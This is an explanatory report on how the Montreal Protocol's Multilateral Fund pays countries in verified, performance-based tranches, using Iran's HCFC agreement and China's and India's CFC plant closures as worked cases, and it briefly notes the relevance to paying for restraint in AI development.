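# Performance-based tranche payments tied to verified phase-out milestones

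## How the Multilateral Fund works and why it began to pay by results

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which countries limit, and eventually end, their production and use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries accepted its limits in exchange for more time and financial help. Developed countries provide this help through the Multilateral Fund, which since the late 1990s has paid out much of it under multi-year agreements. A country promises to keep its national use of a chemical under a ceiling that falls over the years, and the Fund promises a fixed total sum, paid in instalments called tranches. Each tranche normally depends on a check, by someone other than the government, that the country has kept to its schedule. The limits and actions on which a tranche depends are its milestones. The arrangement has now run for more than 25 years, and its record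 is relevant to the newer question of whether governments could pay a state or a company in the same way to hold back from some kinds of artificial intelligence development.

### Consumption and ODP tonnes

The Protocol's limits apply to whole countries. For most groups of chemicals, a government must keep its yearly production and its yearly consumption each under a ceiling. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The figure comes from producers' records and customs data, not from measuring what factories and repair workshops use, so a drum of refrigerant that sits unopened in a warehouse all year counts as consumed.

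Some of these chemicals do far more damage per tonne than others, so the treaty weights them. The weight is a substance's ozone-depleting potential (ODP), its effect relative to that of the same mass of CFC-11, and a tonne multiplied by its weight gives ODP tonnes. Take a country that in one year makes 2,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, a refrigerant with an ODP of 0.055, imports another 100 tonnes and exports 600. It also imports 500 tonnes of HCFC-141b, which foam makers use and which has an ODP of 0.11. Its consumption is then:

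- HCFC-22: (2,000 + 100 − 600) × 0.055 = 82.5 ODP tonnes
- HCFC-141b: 500 × 0.11 = 55 ODP tonnes
- Total: 137.5 ODP tonnes

If the ceiling for that year is 130, the country is 7.5 ODP tonnes over. It could have complied by importing about 68 tonnes less HCFC-141b, by consuming about 136 tonnes less HCFC-22, or by a combination of the two. The treaty leaves that choice to the government.

Three families of chemicals recur in the Fund's history. CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons) were the original refrigerants and foam-blowing gases. HCFCs replaced many of them and harm the ozone layer less. HFCs do not deplete ozone but warm the climate, and countries agreed in the 2016 Kigali Amendment to limit them. The amendment weights HFCs by their warming potential and sets the limits in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

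The ceilings fall in steps. Developing countries had to freeze their CFC consumption in July 1999 at its average for 1995–1997, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85 per cent by 2007 and end it by 2010. For HCFCs, the cuts are 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020, 67.5 per cent by 2025 and 100 per cent by 2030, with a small allowance until 2040 for servicing old equipment. The parties can tighten these steps without writing a new treaty. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that they did so at their second and fourth yearly meetings, in 1990 and 1992.

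### Who receives the money and who decides

The later deadlines and the money are for "Article 5 countries", named after the article of the Protocol that defines them. These are developing countries with an annual consumption of less than 0.3 kg per head. *Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2020) gives this threshold. It is an assessment by MOPAN, a network of 19 donor countries that reviews the bodies they finance. The category includes countries as different in size as China and Lesotho.

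The Fund dates from 1990. The yearly Meeting of the Parties elects its governing body, the Executive Committee, which has seven members from developed countries and seven from Article 5 countries. The Committee meets twice a year and approves each tranche, and a small secretariat in Montreal prepares its work. The money reaches countries mainly through four implementing agencies, which the Multilateral Fund lists as the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the World Bank. A donor may also spend up to 20 per cent of its contribution on its own projects with selected countries. The agencies help governments draw up plans, carry the plans out with them and report back, and the Fund pays the agencies' support costs. At one meeting in 2026, UNIDO won approval for 43 projects in 22 countries, at a cost of US$14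 million, according to the Zawya release *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*.

Every three years the parties negotiate a "replenishment", the Fund's budget for the next three years. Before the negotiations, the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, a standing group of experts, estimates how much money Article 5 countries will need in order to comply.

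The Fund's terms of reference, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IX*, bar it from making commitments before it has received the contributions. This rule is hard to reconcile with a ten-year agreement, so the Committee approves the total in principle and commits the money one tranche at a time. Instalments therefore protect the Fund's cash position as well as its leverage, but the recipient country carries some risk that later donors will be less generous than the ones who signed.

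### Paying for one factory at a time

In its early years the Fund financed conversions factory by factory. An agency would identify a company, such as a refrigerator maker that used CFCs in both the cooling circuit and the insulating foam, work out the cost of switching, and bring a proposal to the Committee. The Fund paid the "agreed incremental cost", meaning the extra expense of switching minus any savings. This could include a new foaming machine, fire protection for a flammable substitute, and, for a limited time, the higher price of materials. Deciding what counted as extra took much argument. The Multilateral Fund's *All Issues*, an index of the Committee's decisions, still has separate headings for operating costs, equipment, taxes and duties, savings and overruns, ownership and exports, and bankruptcy.

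The method had merits, since an engineer could visit the factory, see the new line running and confirm that the old one was scrap. But the Protocol's limits apply to countries, and projects could succeed without lowering national consumption. Suppose ten foam plants use 100 tonnes of CFC-11 each, and the Fund pays three of them to convert. Once they have converted, national use drops from 1,000 tonnes to 700. If the other seven then grow by 8 per cent a year, five years later they use about 1,029 tonnes between them, more than the country used at the start, even though every project succeeded. The conversions may even help the remaining plants to grow, since having three fewer buyers makes CFCs cheaper.

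Each project also had its own claimed tonnage, and unless someone checked these claims against the country's reported total, the Fund could in principle pay to eliminate more than the country had ever used.

A contract with a factory could not fix either fault, because a factory has no control over its competitors. A government can control them by issuing import licences, setting quotas for producers and banning new plants, but it has little reason to make the political effort while the money depends only on what happens inside particular factories.

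### From sector plans to decision 35/57

The Committee first departed from this practice on a large scale in November 1997, when it approved a plan for China's entire halon industry. Halons are fire-extinguishing chemicals with very high ODPs. The plan was worth US$62 million, and the World Bank was its implementing agency. China committed to reducing national production and consumption on a yearly schedule, and the Fund paid in yearly instalments. Agreements to close China's and India's CFC plants followed in 1999, and later plans covered the CFC use of entire countries.

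The change came when it did because the CFC freeze took effect in July 1999, giving Article 5 countries binding limits for the first time. A government that exceeded its limit could hardly excuse the breach by pointing to the factories it had converted. The Committee called this new phase the compliance period and spent much of 2001 on a strategy for it, which led to decision 35/57 that December.

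The decision made further funding conditional on a country's commitment to permanent reductions in its aggregate consumption and production. To measure these reductions, the Committee needed a starting point for each country, and it offered two ways to calculate one for CFCs. A country could take its treaty baseline, the 1995–1997 average, and subtract the consumption covered by later Fund projects and by projects still unfinished when the baseline was set. Or it could take its latest reported consumption, for 1999 or 2000, and subtract the reductions that approved projects had yet to deliver. The remainder was the most consumption that the Fund would ever pay that country to eliminate. The Committee said it wanted to treat all Article 5 countries equally.

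Suppose a country's starting point before subtraction is 1,000 ODP tonnes and earlier projects account for 350. The country has 650 tonnes of "remaining eligible consumption". If it signs an agreement covering all 650, it has no eligible consumption left for the Fund to pay for. If a new foam plant opens two years later and pushes consumption back up, the Fund owes nothing for converting it, and the government must find the reduction elsewhere at its own expense. Under the project method, the country could have applied for money to convert the plant.

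Decision 35/57 thus moved the risk of growth from the payer to the recipient. It also offered Article 5 governments a known sum over several years, more say over where to spend it, and fewer arguments in Montreal about the price of a single machine. Whether the bargain was fair depended heavily on the starting figure, since an older one would disadvantage a country whose economy had grown quickly since the mid-1990s.

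That argument has never been fully settled. For HFCs, the parties kept the rule. Text published by the Ozone Secretariat refers back to the earlier decision and defines remaining eligible consumption as the starting point "less the amount funded by previously approved projects". Yet the Executive Committee's report for 2025 shows that the Committee had by then agreed how much to pay for different kinds of HFC reduction, while the starting point was still under discussion. The starting point matters because it limits how many tonnes a country can be paid to cut at those rates.

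### Inputs, actions and outcomes

A payer can tie any payment for restraint to inputs, actions or outcomes.

An input is something the money buys, such as a foaming machine, a set of refrigerant identifiers for customs officers, or a training course. An invoice and a visit are enough to prove the purchase. But the payer bears nearly all the risk that the purchase changes nothing, because a customs officer, for example, can complete the course and still let an illegal shipment through.

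An action is a step that the recipient takes, such as closing a plant, dismantling a production line or passing a law that requires import licences. An inspector can usually confirm it, and the confirmation stays valid for a long time if the step is hard to reverse. However, production can still move to another site (displacement), and the government may not enforce a licensing law.

An outcome is the condition the payer ultimately wants, in this case national consumption below an agreed limit. Paying for it lets the recipient choose the cheapest route and gives the government a reason to watch everyone in the country, including firms that received no money. It is also the hardest of these to verify and the one the recipient controls least. A recession can bring consumption under the limit without any effort, and a hot summer or smuggling can push it over despite real work. Consumption is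 also calculated from records, so it leaves out whatever went unrecorded, and that amount can still be large. HFC-23 is a strong greenhouse gas that arises as a by-product of chemical manufacture. In November 2026 the parties were still discussing why the atmosphere contained more of it than countries' reports could explain, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The Fund's agreements combine all of these. A tranche typically depends on an outcome, in that consumption must have stayed within the limits for the years since the last payment, and on evidence of actions, in that the country must have made good progress with the work the previous tranche financed. The money goes largely into inputs for the next period. A poor country cannot finance several years of conversions and wait to be paid, so each tranche after the first rewards the last period and supplies working capital for the next.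 The first tranche has to be paid on the country's promise to meet its targets, because there are no results to reward yet.

MOPAN's assessors counted the independent verification for each tranche among the key strengths of the Fund's monitoring. But they found that programme proposals did not explicitly analyse the assumptions on which lasting results depended. They called the Fund's record sustainable only "until the recent CFC-11 revelations", a reference to large unexplained emissions of a chemical that the world had supposedly stopped making. For countries that consume very little, the Committee asks for verification reports on only a selection of agreements.

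### The Fund's size and its next three years

The Fund reports that it had allocated US$4.5 billion to developing countries by June 2026, across 10,584 projects in 144 countries. The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* also reports that from 1991 to 2025 donors pledged US$5.14 billion, the Committee approved US$4.49 billion, and the Fund paid out US$3.90 billion. The Fund reports that 510,094 ODP tonnes of production and consumption were eliminated. Dividing approvals by tonnes gives roughly US$8,800 per ODP tonne, but this is a crude average because the same money also pays for ozone offices, training and the newer work on HFCs.

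HFCs now drive the demand for funds. By October 2026, plans for the first stage of the HFC phase-down had been approved for 91 countries, at a total of US$174.5 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). That averages under US$2 million per country, and later stages will cost more.

The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026 and agreed on a budget of US$695 million for 2027–2029, of which US$360 million is new money and US$335 million is carried over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set the 2024–2026 budget at US$965 million, including US$525.6 million in new contributions, so new money has fallen by almost a third.

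The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel set out its method in *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), where verification has its own heading in the estimates for both HCFCs and HFCs. Its latest figures, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* reported during the meeting, put the need for 2027–2029 at between US$1.230 billion and US$1.692 billion. The agreed sum covers between 41 and 57 per cent of that. The Ozone Secretariat called the package adequate. Many delegates thought it did not match what countries would need, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

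According to the campaign group EIA, US delegates had argued repeatedly in the 2025 talks over the panel's mandate that the last replenishment was too high and that the Committee was unlikely to approve much more than half of it. A carry-over of US$335 million lends that argument some support. But a fund that pays only after verification will hold unspent money whenever countries run late, and MOPAN had already listed delays among the Fund's problems. An unspent balance can mean that the need was smaller than the experts thought or that the conditions were working as intended, and a donor cannot tell which from the total alone.

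The difference matters to a country halfway through a multi-year agreement, because its ceilings are fixed for years ahead while the money for its later tranches depends on a negotiation every three years. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 22–27 October 2023* (2023) noted that some delegations at the 2023 meeting questioned whether contributions to the Fund were binding at all. The compromise on the budget came into doubt in the final hours but held.

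## Iran's HCFC agreement, clause by clause

Iran's HCFC agreement with the Executive Committee is a fairly typical multi-year agreement. Countries phase out HCFCs in stages under national plans, with a separate agreement for each stage, and Iran's updated stage I agreement sets limits up to 2018. The treaty froze HCFC use in 2013 at the average of 2009 and 2010. Iran agreed to keep its consumption at or below 380.5 ODP tonnes that year and to cut it to 266.35 ODP tonnes by 2018. In return, the Committee agreed in principle to provide US$9.99 million, with UNDP as the lead implementing agency.

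Little of the wording is specific to Iran. The Committee approved a template in July 2010, which UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) reproduces in full. The Multilateral Fund's US$270 million *Updated Agreement Between the Government of China and the Executive Committee* repeats the same clauses with some additions. Updates were to be expected because the Committee let countries sign on the basis of forecast consumption and corrected the starting point once the actual figures were available.

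The agreement's 2018 limit is stricter than the Protocol's. The Protocol required a 10 per cent cut by 2015 and no further cut until 2020, so it still allowed Iran about 342 ODP tonnes in 2018. Had Iran consumed 300 tonnes that year, it would have complied with the Protocol but breached the agreement. Any pressure to make the last 76 tonnes of cuts by 2018 rather than 2020 therefore had to come from the agreement.

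The Fund also paid for more tonnes than the limits required Iran to give up. The grant covers 164.4 ODP tonnes, at an average of about US$60,800 per tonne, while the limits fall by 114.15 tonnes. The other 50 tonnes leave room for growth among users outside the plan. Similarly, in China's agreement the Fund pays for about 3,386 tonnes, while the limit falls by 1,887. Paragraph 2 of the standard text carries over the rule of decision 35/57, so Iran can claim no further money for consumption above its final limit of 266.35 tonnes.

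### The five conditions in paragraph 5

Iran must meet five conditions before the Committee approves a tranche. The standard text sets the deadline for evidence at about two months before the meeting.

The main condition is that the country has kept within its limits in all "relevant years", meaning every year since the Committee approved the plan except those for which consumption data are not yet due. Consumption below the limit in one year does not offset an excess in another. Because data for a year become available only after it ends, a request made in November 2014 can be checked against consumption only up to 2013.

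Someone independent must also have verified that the country met those limits, unless the Committee has decided to do without verification.

The third condition requires the country to report on the work financed by the previous tranche, to have reached "a significant level of implementation" of that work, and to have disbursed more than 20 per cent of the money. For a US$2 million tranche, that means more than US$400,000. The disbursement threshold stops unspent tranches from piling up, but meeting it is weak evidence of progress, since a deposit on a foaming machine counts as disbursement before the supplier has built the machine. The agreement does not define "significant", so the Committee and its secretariat must judge whether a country has met that requirement.

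The country must also submit a plan for the period up to the next tranche. This plan is less binding than the limits. Under the 2010 template, a government could move money between activities and report it afterwards, as long as the changes involved less than 30 per cent of the last tranche and did not affect the Fund's policies or the terms of the agreement. China's agreement has a stricter rule, requiring prior approval to add or remove any activity that costs more than 20 per cent of the last tranche or US$2.5 million, whichever is lower.

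The fifth condition, which is not in the 2010 template, is a working system of licences and quotas. Under such a system, the government divides the national limit among importers, and customs officers turn away shipments without a licence. For example, licences for 4,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and 1,459 tonnes of HCFC-141b would use up Iran's entire 380.5 ODP tonnes. Without quotas, a government can report its consumption at the end of the year but has little means of controlling it. The condition applies to requests from the Committee's 68th meeting, in December 2012, onwards. The government that runs the system must itself confirm that the system exists, is enforceable and can keep the country in compliance.

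### Who checks the consumption figure

The verifier works from official import and export records, largely by comparing the quotas the government issued, the licences importers used, the customs entries, and the total the country reported. This can reveal an importer who exceeded a quota, a shipment without a licence, or a national total that does not match the customs data. Cylinders that crossed the border unrecorded, or that the importer declared as a different gas, would go undetected. China's agreement adds inspections of a sample of converted production lines, but these do not detect smuggling either.

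Some consumption escapes the records because foam makers often buy HCFC-141b already mixed into polyol, another foam ingredient. In 2009 the Committee was unsure whether countries counted the HCFC in these blends when they reported their consumption. A verifier could confirm every customs entry for pure HCFC-141b and still miss the tonnes imported in blends. According to UNEP, the Committee decided in 2010 that countries that had not counted the blends could still get money to phase them out, but had to list the foam companies and the amounts separately and promise a ban by the time the last foam plant converted. The problem has returned with HFCs, and in 2025 the Committee asked countries to consider setting up ways to record the HFCs in imported blends, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025).

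The Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) expresses concern that total HCFC production in developing countries has exceeded their total consumption every year since 2014. Sales to developed countries could explain the gap, but so could exports that no importing country recorded. A verifier who looks at only one country's books cannot tell the two apart.

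UNDP selects the verifier. Under the standard text, the lead agency does so after consulting the country and "taking into account any views expressed". Iran's ozone office and UNDP can both comment on the verifier's draft before the final report goes to the Committee. UNDP also carries out much of the plan, helps Iran write its progress reports and earns a fee on the money it handles. For China, the agencies' fees come to US$19.8 million on top of the US$270 million grant. A critical verification report can delay both Iran's next tranche and UNDP's fee on it.

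The verifier is therefore reasonably independent of the ministry that compiles the figures, but much less independent of the agency whose work is under review. China's agreement separates the roles a little further, with UNDP as lead agency and the World Bank verifying national consumption, though the World Bank also runs a US$73 million foam programme under the same agreement.

The arrangement has advantages. An agency with an office in the country can obtain customs files that an outside auditor might wait months for, and the agreement requires the government to grant any reasonable request for information. Auditors in other fields also show their drafts to the people they audit, to catch misunderstandings. The weakness is that the Committee, which pays, sees only the result. Because the 2010 template does not require anyone to send it the draft or the comments on the draft, its members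 cannot tell whether a finding was softened before the final version.

The Committee's secretariat also reviews every funding request. In the year to July 2010 it reviewed 355, and the total requested fell from US$169.8 million to US$132.4 million during review. The secretariat scrutinises costs seriously, but for consumption it depends on the same reports as everyone else. Checks of this kind should work well against careless record-keeping and an over-generous ozone office, but they are poorly suited to a case in which the importer and the officials both want a shipment to go unrecorded.

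### Most of the money comes before the first limit

The schedule puts US$8.60 million of Iran's US$9.99 million, or 86 per cent, in 2011 and 2012. No limit applied in those years, so Iran met the main condition automatically. The last tranche is due in 2015, before consumption data for that year exist.

| Period | Iran's limit (ODP tonnes) | Scheduled funding | Latest year of consumption a tranche could test |
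|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–2012 | None | US$8.60 million | None |
| 2013–2015 | 380.5 in 2013 | US$1.39 million | 2014 |
| 2016–2018 | 266.35 in 2018 | None | None |

At most 14 per cent of the grant depended on any consumption figure. None of it depended on a reduction in consumption, because in 2013 and 2014 the treaty required countries only to stay at their baseline.

Iran's terms were not unusually soft. In 2010 the Committee instructed those drafting agreements to schedule the last tranche after the country had reported its 2013 consumption, which ensured a check on the freeze but not on any later limit. China's agreement follows the same pattern with much larger sums. It schedules US$159.9 million of the US$270 million total, or 59 per cent, for 2011 and 2012, and the Committee was to consider the last tranche at its final meeting of 2015. China's limit fell by 10 per cent that year,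 but no payment had to wait for proof that China had met the lower limit.

The Fund pays early because each tranche has to finance the next round of work. If the Fund had held most of the money until 2019, when the 2018 data became available, Iran would have had to pay for the conversions itself.

After the Committee approves money, the implementing agencies pay it out as the work proceeds. In mid-2010 the agencies had not yet paid out about US$286 million, or 11 per cent of the money approved since the Fund began. Under the template, the lead agency is responsible for ensuring that payments to the country follow agreed indicators, so an agency can still hold back money from a company that has not done the work. This gives the Fund some control over particular projects after approval, but a company that has converted on time is entitled to its money even if other importers have pushed the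 country over its limit.

### Withholding, reinstatement and the penalty

Under paragraph 11, a country that misses a limit or otherwise breaks the agreement loses its entitlement to be paid on the agreed schedule. The Committee may then reinstate the funding on a revised schedule, once the country has shown that it has met all the obligations due before the next tranche. Up to this point, the funding has been delayed but not reduced.

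The Committee also has discretion to reduce the grant permanently, by a fixed amount for each unit of consumption above that year's limit. It discusses each case separately. It used a penalty clause in one case in April 2010, three months before it approved the template.

The standard text adds that, once the Committee has decided on a case, that case will not prevent future tranches. Paragraph 5 requires a country to have met its limits in *all* relevant years, and a country cannot later reduce what it consumed in 2013. Without the added sentence, a strict reading of paragraph 5 would make a single breach a permanent bar on funding, leaving the country little reason to return to compliance.

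The size of the penalty in Iran's agreement, US$124 per ODP tonne, is harder to make sense of. If Iran exceeded its limit by 10 ODP tonnes, or about 182 tonnes of HCFC-22, it would lose US$1,240 from a grant of almost US$10 million. The penalty for each excess ODP tonne is about 0.2 per cent of what the Fund had paid on average to eliminate one.

The drafters almost certainly meant kilograms. China's agreement, which otherwise has nearly the same penalty clause, applies the reduction to "each ODP kg". The Fund also sets its prices by the kilogram. In 2010 it paid larger consumers US$4.50 per kilogram for cuts in refrigerator and air-conditioner servicing, which for HCFC-22 is about US$82 per ODP kilogram. A penalty of US$124 per ODP kilogram is of the same order, and is about twice the average of US$60.80 that Iran received per ODP kilogram. The doubling looks deliberate, since a country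 that took the money and did not make the cut would lose twice the payment. The error probably came from the 2010 template, which had a blank for the dollar figure followed by the words "per ODP tonne". Filling in a per-kilogram figure without changing the unit would have produced Iran's text.

The choice of unit changes every result by a factor of a thousand.

| Consumption above the limit in one year | Penalty at US$124 per ODP tonne | Penalty at US$124 per ODP kg |
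|---|---|---|
| 10 ODP tonnes | US$1,240 | US$1.24 million |
| 50 ODP tonnes | US$6,200 | US$6.2 million |
| 114.15 ODP tonnes (2018 consumption still at the 2013 limit) | US$14,155 | US$14.2 million, more than the whole grant |

On the literal reading, the penalty is too small to deter anyone. Even if Iran had ignored the 2018 limit altogether, the penalty would have been less than the price of a small car. On the kilogram reading, the penalty is severe, but it is limited by the funding left to approve, because the clause reduces funding under the agreement and does not oblige a country to repay what it has already spent. After 2012 only US$1.39 million remained to be approved. Exceeding the 2013 limit by 11.2 tonnes, or about 3 per cent, would have used up all of it, and any further excess would not have increased the penalty. By 2018 there was no tranche left to reduce, so no penalty could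 have applied on either reading.

Neither the Committee nor Iran had reason to dispute the wording while Iran stayed within its limits. If they had, Iran could have cited the text it had signed, and the Committee would have had to argue that its own contract contained a mistake.

### What leverage remains after the last tranche

Under the standard text, an agreement ends a year after its last limit, which for Iran means the end of 2019. Reporting duties, including the verification report, continue until then. But the standard text requires that report "together with each tranche request", and on the original schedule Iran would make no requests after 2015. The agreement therefore did not make clear who would verify the 2018 figure or when.

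Iran still had the prospect of funding for the next stage. If its starting point was the same as its 2013 limit, it had about 216 ODP tonnes of eligible consumption left after stage I. At stage I's average funding per tonne, that would be worth about US$13 million, more than nine times the stage I funding still to come after 2012. A government that expects to negotiate with the same Committee for that much money has good reason to comply with its current agreement. If the country signs the next agreement before the last limit of the old one takes effect, the new agreement can also include that limit and attach new tranches to it.

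Iran went on to a second stage, which UNDP (2025) says supports the country in meeting its 2025 targets. The Ozone Secretariat lists at least US$4.4 million in approved funding for Iran's ongoing HCFC plan, as of the end of 2025. UNDP describes stage I as successfully completed, but it was the plan's lead agency, and completion alone does not show what kept Iran on course. Possible reasons include the hope of further money, the 50 tonnes of slack between what the Fund paid for and what the limits required, and a weak economy that held down demand for air conditioners.

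This kind of leverage lasts only as long as there is a next stage. It is also informal, because the standard stage I text does not make later funding depend on meeting the final limit. The Committee has managed with contracts that pay out early because countries in the Fund's system have had a long series of next stages, from CFCs to HCFCs and now to HFCs.

### How the template has changed since 2010

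The 2010 version made an exception to verification for small consumers, defined as countries with an HCFC baseline of 360 metric tonnes or less. Each year the Committee would choose 20 per cent of those with approved plans, and the others needed no verification. If the choice is random each time, about a third of these countries will go five years in a row without verification. A chosen country's report must cover every relevant year for which the Committee has not yet received one, including earlier years.

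The exception exists because checking every small consumer before every tranche could easily have cost more than the reductions. In 2010 the Committee set the funding for a country that used less than 15 tonnes of HCFCs in servicing at US$51,700 for the entire period to 2015. The Committee now allows up to US$30,000 for verifying one small country, 58 per cent of that sum.

By 2016 the Committee was preparing agreements for the second stage, and its members disagreed about the penalty clause. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2016) lists the clause among the points that delayed approval of the new template from November 2015 to May 2016. The same report refers to a requirement to hold back at least 10 per cent of the refrigeration servicing money until the last tranche. For a small country whose HCFCs all go into servicing, this holds back at least a tenth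 of the whole grant. Under the 2010 rates, a country using between 200 and 320 tonnes would get US$560,000 for the period to 2020, with at least US$56,000 of it held until the last tranche. The rule covers only servicing, however, so a country with a large manufacturing sector can still receive nearly everything early. It also does not require the last tranche to come after the last limit.

In the same year, four countries asked for two or more tranches at a single meeting. Some had fallen behind and wanted to merge late tranches, while others were small consumers that wanted money early to buy equipment in one order. The Committee agreed to consider such requests case by case. Merging tranches saves paperwork, and a small country may get a better price for its equipment. But merging also removes a checkpoint, because the Committee can no longer refuse the second payment based on what happened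 after the first.

The newest template is for HFC agreements under the Kigali Amendment. In December 2024 the Committee agreed on all of it, including the conditions for a tranche, except Appendices 1-A and 2-A, which had to wait for a decision on the funding criteria. In the HCFC version, those two appendices contain the starting points, the yearly limits and the payment schedule.

Verification of small consumers has become broader. From 2026 the secretariat gives the Committee a yearly list of countries that used 360 metric tonnes of HFCs or less in servicing during their baseline years, have a tranche due the following year and have never received money for an HFC verification. The Committee can approve checks for those countries. Over time this should reach every small consumer at least once, whereas the old sample could miss the same country year after year. A check can cost up to US$30,000,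 or US$45,000 if the verifier also checks HCFCs on the same visit. The grants are also larger now. The smallest consumers get US$135,000 towards the first 10 per cent cut in HFCs, so a check of HFCs alone costs up to 22 per cent of the grant.

The Committee also encouraged these countries to have their baseline years verified. Every later limit is a percentage of the baseline, so a country that overstates it is allowed more in each following year. The old agreements concentrated on the years after signature, when a government has a reason to report too little. Baseline verification is voluntary for now, so a government that has inflated its baseline can decline it.

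## Paying China and India to close their CFC plants

Thousands of importers, factories and repair workshops contribute to a country's consumption of a chemical, but few companies make it. India, for example, had four CFC producers. Closing plants also cuts off supply to buyers abroad whom no verifier will visit. The Executive Committee therefore made separate agreements for production, and in 1999 it approved them for China and India, the two largest producers among developing countries. It promised China US$150 million to close all its CFC plants over ten years, according to the environmental news site edie. It promised India US$82 million, also over ten years.

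Both agreements limited national production and included a penalty clause for exceeding the limits. The World Bank was the implementing agency for both. China's grant averaged US$15 million a year, and the project included training for local environmental officials.

### Pricing a closure

A refrigerator maker can go on selling refrigerators after it gives up CFCs, so the Fund pays for its new equipment, but a CFC maker loses its product. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* (2000) describes India's grant as compensation for the losses that producers would suffer by keeping to yearly ceilings. The right price therefore depends on what a plant would have earned if it had stayed open, which nobody can observe.

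To narrow the argument, the Fund orders an independent technical audit of the industry before it negotiates. The Committee adopted general instructions for these audits in 1995. Under the version for HCFC plants, which UNEP published in 2010, auditors establish how much each plant could make in a full year and how much it has made. They also record the plant's costs for raw materials, energy and labour and the price of its product, and estimate how many years it has left. The audit team answers to the head of the Fund's secretariat, which makes it more independent than the verifier of a standard HCFC agreement, whom an implementing agency selects.

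Suppose a plant makes US$1 million a year by selling 5,000 tonnes at a profit of US$200 a tonne. If it would otherwise have run for another eight years, those profits are worth about US$5.3 million today at a discount rate of 10 per cent. If it would have run for fifteen, they are worth about US$7.6 million. The owner therefore has an incentive to argue for the longer life, and the donors for the shorter one. For CFCs, the treaty limited how long a life the owner could claim, because production had to end by 2010 and a plant could count on only about a decade of lawful profits.

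*To fix the hole* (2000), an article in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, reports that India asked for US$250 million to close its CFC plants and accepted less than a third of that after four years of debate.

Closing production cost the Fund less per tonne than converting users did. UNEP's figures to mid-2010 show US$344.8 million approved for production-sector investment projects covering 91,814 ODP tonnes, or about US$3,760 per tonne. The average was about US$5,860 for foam projects and about US$10,700 for refrigeration projects. However, this comparison overstates the advantage of closures, because when a country both makes and uses a chemical, the Fund pays once to end production and again to convert users, and neither payment achieves much without the other. Users have an incentive to import or smuggle the chemical if only the plants close, and producers look for customers elsewhere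 if only the users convert.

### From the Fund to the factory

The conditions that the Committee set in Montreal reached plant managers through two further contracts. China had already signed the first, the World Bank's *Ozone Projects Trust Fund Grant Agreement* (1997), for its halon plan. The agreement also covered other industries, including producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and the CFC closures became part of the same project. The agreement was originally worth up to US$100 million, but according to the World Bank (2014), the Fund eventually put US$440 million through the project.

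For each industry, China's environmental protection agency (NEPA) wrote a multi-year plan and then a programme for each year. Each programme had to state the baseline, the year's target, the money available, the policies the government would use and what individual companies would do. Both the World Bank and the Executive Committee had to approve it. The Bank then paid most of the year's money in three steps.

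| Share of the year's money | Evidence about production | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| First 50% | The previous year's total was within its target, or the first nine months of that year used no more than 80% of it | An approved programme for the new year |
| Next 30% | The previous year's full total was within its target | Signed contracts with firms that would bring the total down to the new target, and a progress report |
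| Last 20% | An independent audit of the previous year's programme | A further progress report |

Under the nine-month rule, the government could request the next year's money before the current year ended. Suppose the target was 30,000 tonnes and plants had made 24,000 by the end of September. That is exactly 80 per cent of the target, so the Bank could release the first half of the next year's money. At the same pace, the plants would make 32,000 tonnes by the end of the year, and the Bank would have to withhold the next 30 per cent. China could therefore receive half of the next year's money before anyone knew that it had missed the current year's target.

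The audit was due by 1 July of the following year, and only the last 20 per cent of the year's grant depended on it, or about US$3 million of an average US$15 million. The rest could be paid on evidence that the government supplied and the Bank accepted. Other documents could add conditions, so the CFC programme may have been stricter than this general text. The tests of past performance did not apply in the first year of a new industry's plan because, as with the first tranche of any agreement, there was no earlier performance to verify.

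The requirement for signed contracts has no equivalent in the standard HCFC agreement. Halfway through the payments, the Bank could add up the reductions that companies had promised and check whether they were enough to meet the national target, while there was still time to sign more contracts.

Under these contracts, which the agreement calls "ODS Reduction Contracts", the government paid a company a set amount for each unit of production or use that it gave up. The government chose the companies through annual auctions, accepting the offers with the lowest cost per kilogram. For example, suppose the government needed to cut 2,000 tonnes and three producers each offered to give up 1,000 tonnes, at US$1.80, US$2.40 and US$3.10 a kilogram. It would accept the first two offers and pay US$4.2 million. The auctions led companies to reveal information about their costs that they would otherwise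 keep to themselves, although this works less well when there are few bidders and they know one another.

Auctions that pay firms to cut production also tend to draw their cheapest offers from old, unprofitable plants that are about to close, so the buyer may pay for closures that would have happened anyway. A national ceiling on production limits this problem. Even if the first plants to sell were already failing, the government had to keep buying or use its legal powers until total production came down.

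Contracts alone would have had the same flaw as paying for one factory at a time, because plants without a contract could expand. Production quotas prevent this by legally capping each plant's output. The 1997 agreement could not take effect until China had put a quota system for halon production in force, and each annual programme had to list the policies that would support it. For other chemicals, too, China has typically banned new capacity a couple of years before a treaty freeze. With quotas in place, the government was in effect buying back permission to produce. To lower the ceiling from 40,000 tonnes to 36,000, it had to buy or withdraw 4,000 tonnes of quota, and the companies that kept their quotas could not produce more to make up the difference.

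The agreement also put some pressure on officials, because NEPA's management fee of up to 1.5 per cent of each year's money also came in instalments, of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, each with its own preconditions. China had to repay anything it spent on purposes outside the agreement, and the Bank could cancel money for a contract if it found fraud that China had failed to deal with. The repayment rule did not apply to missed targets, and a company that gave up its quota and was paid could keep the money even if the country exceeded its ceiling.

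### Verification inside the plant

A plant's own production log is the easiest record to falsify, so verifiers compare it with other records. Raw material records are especially useful because chemistry sets the minimum amount needed to make each tonne of CFC.

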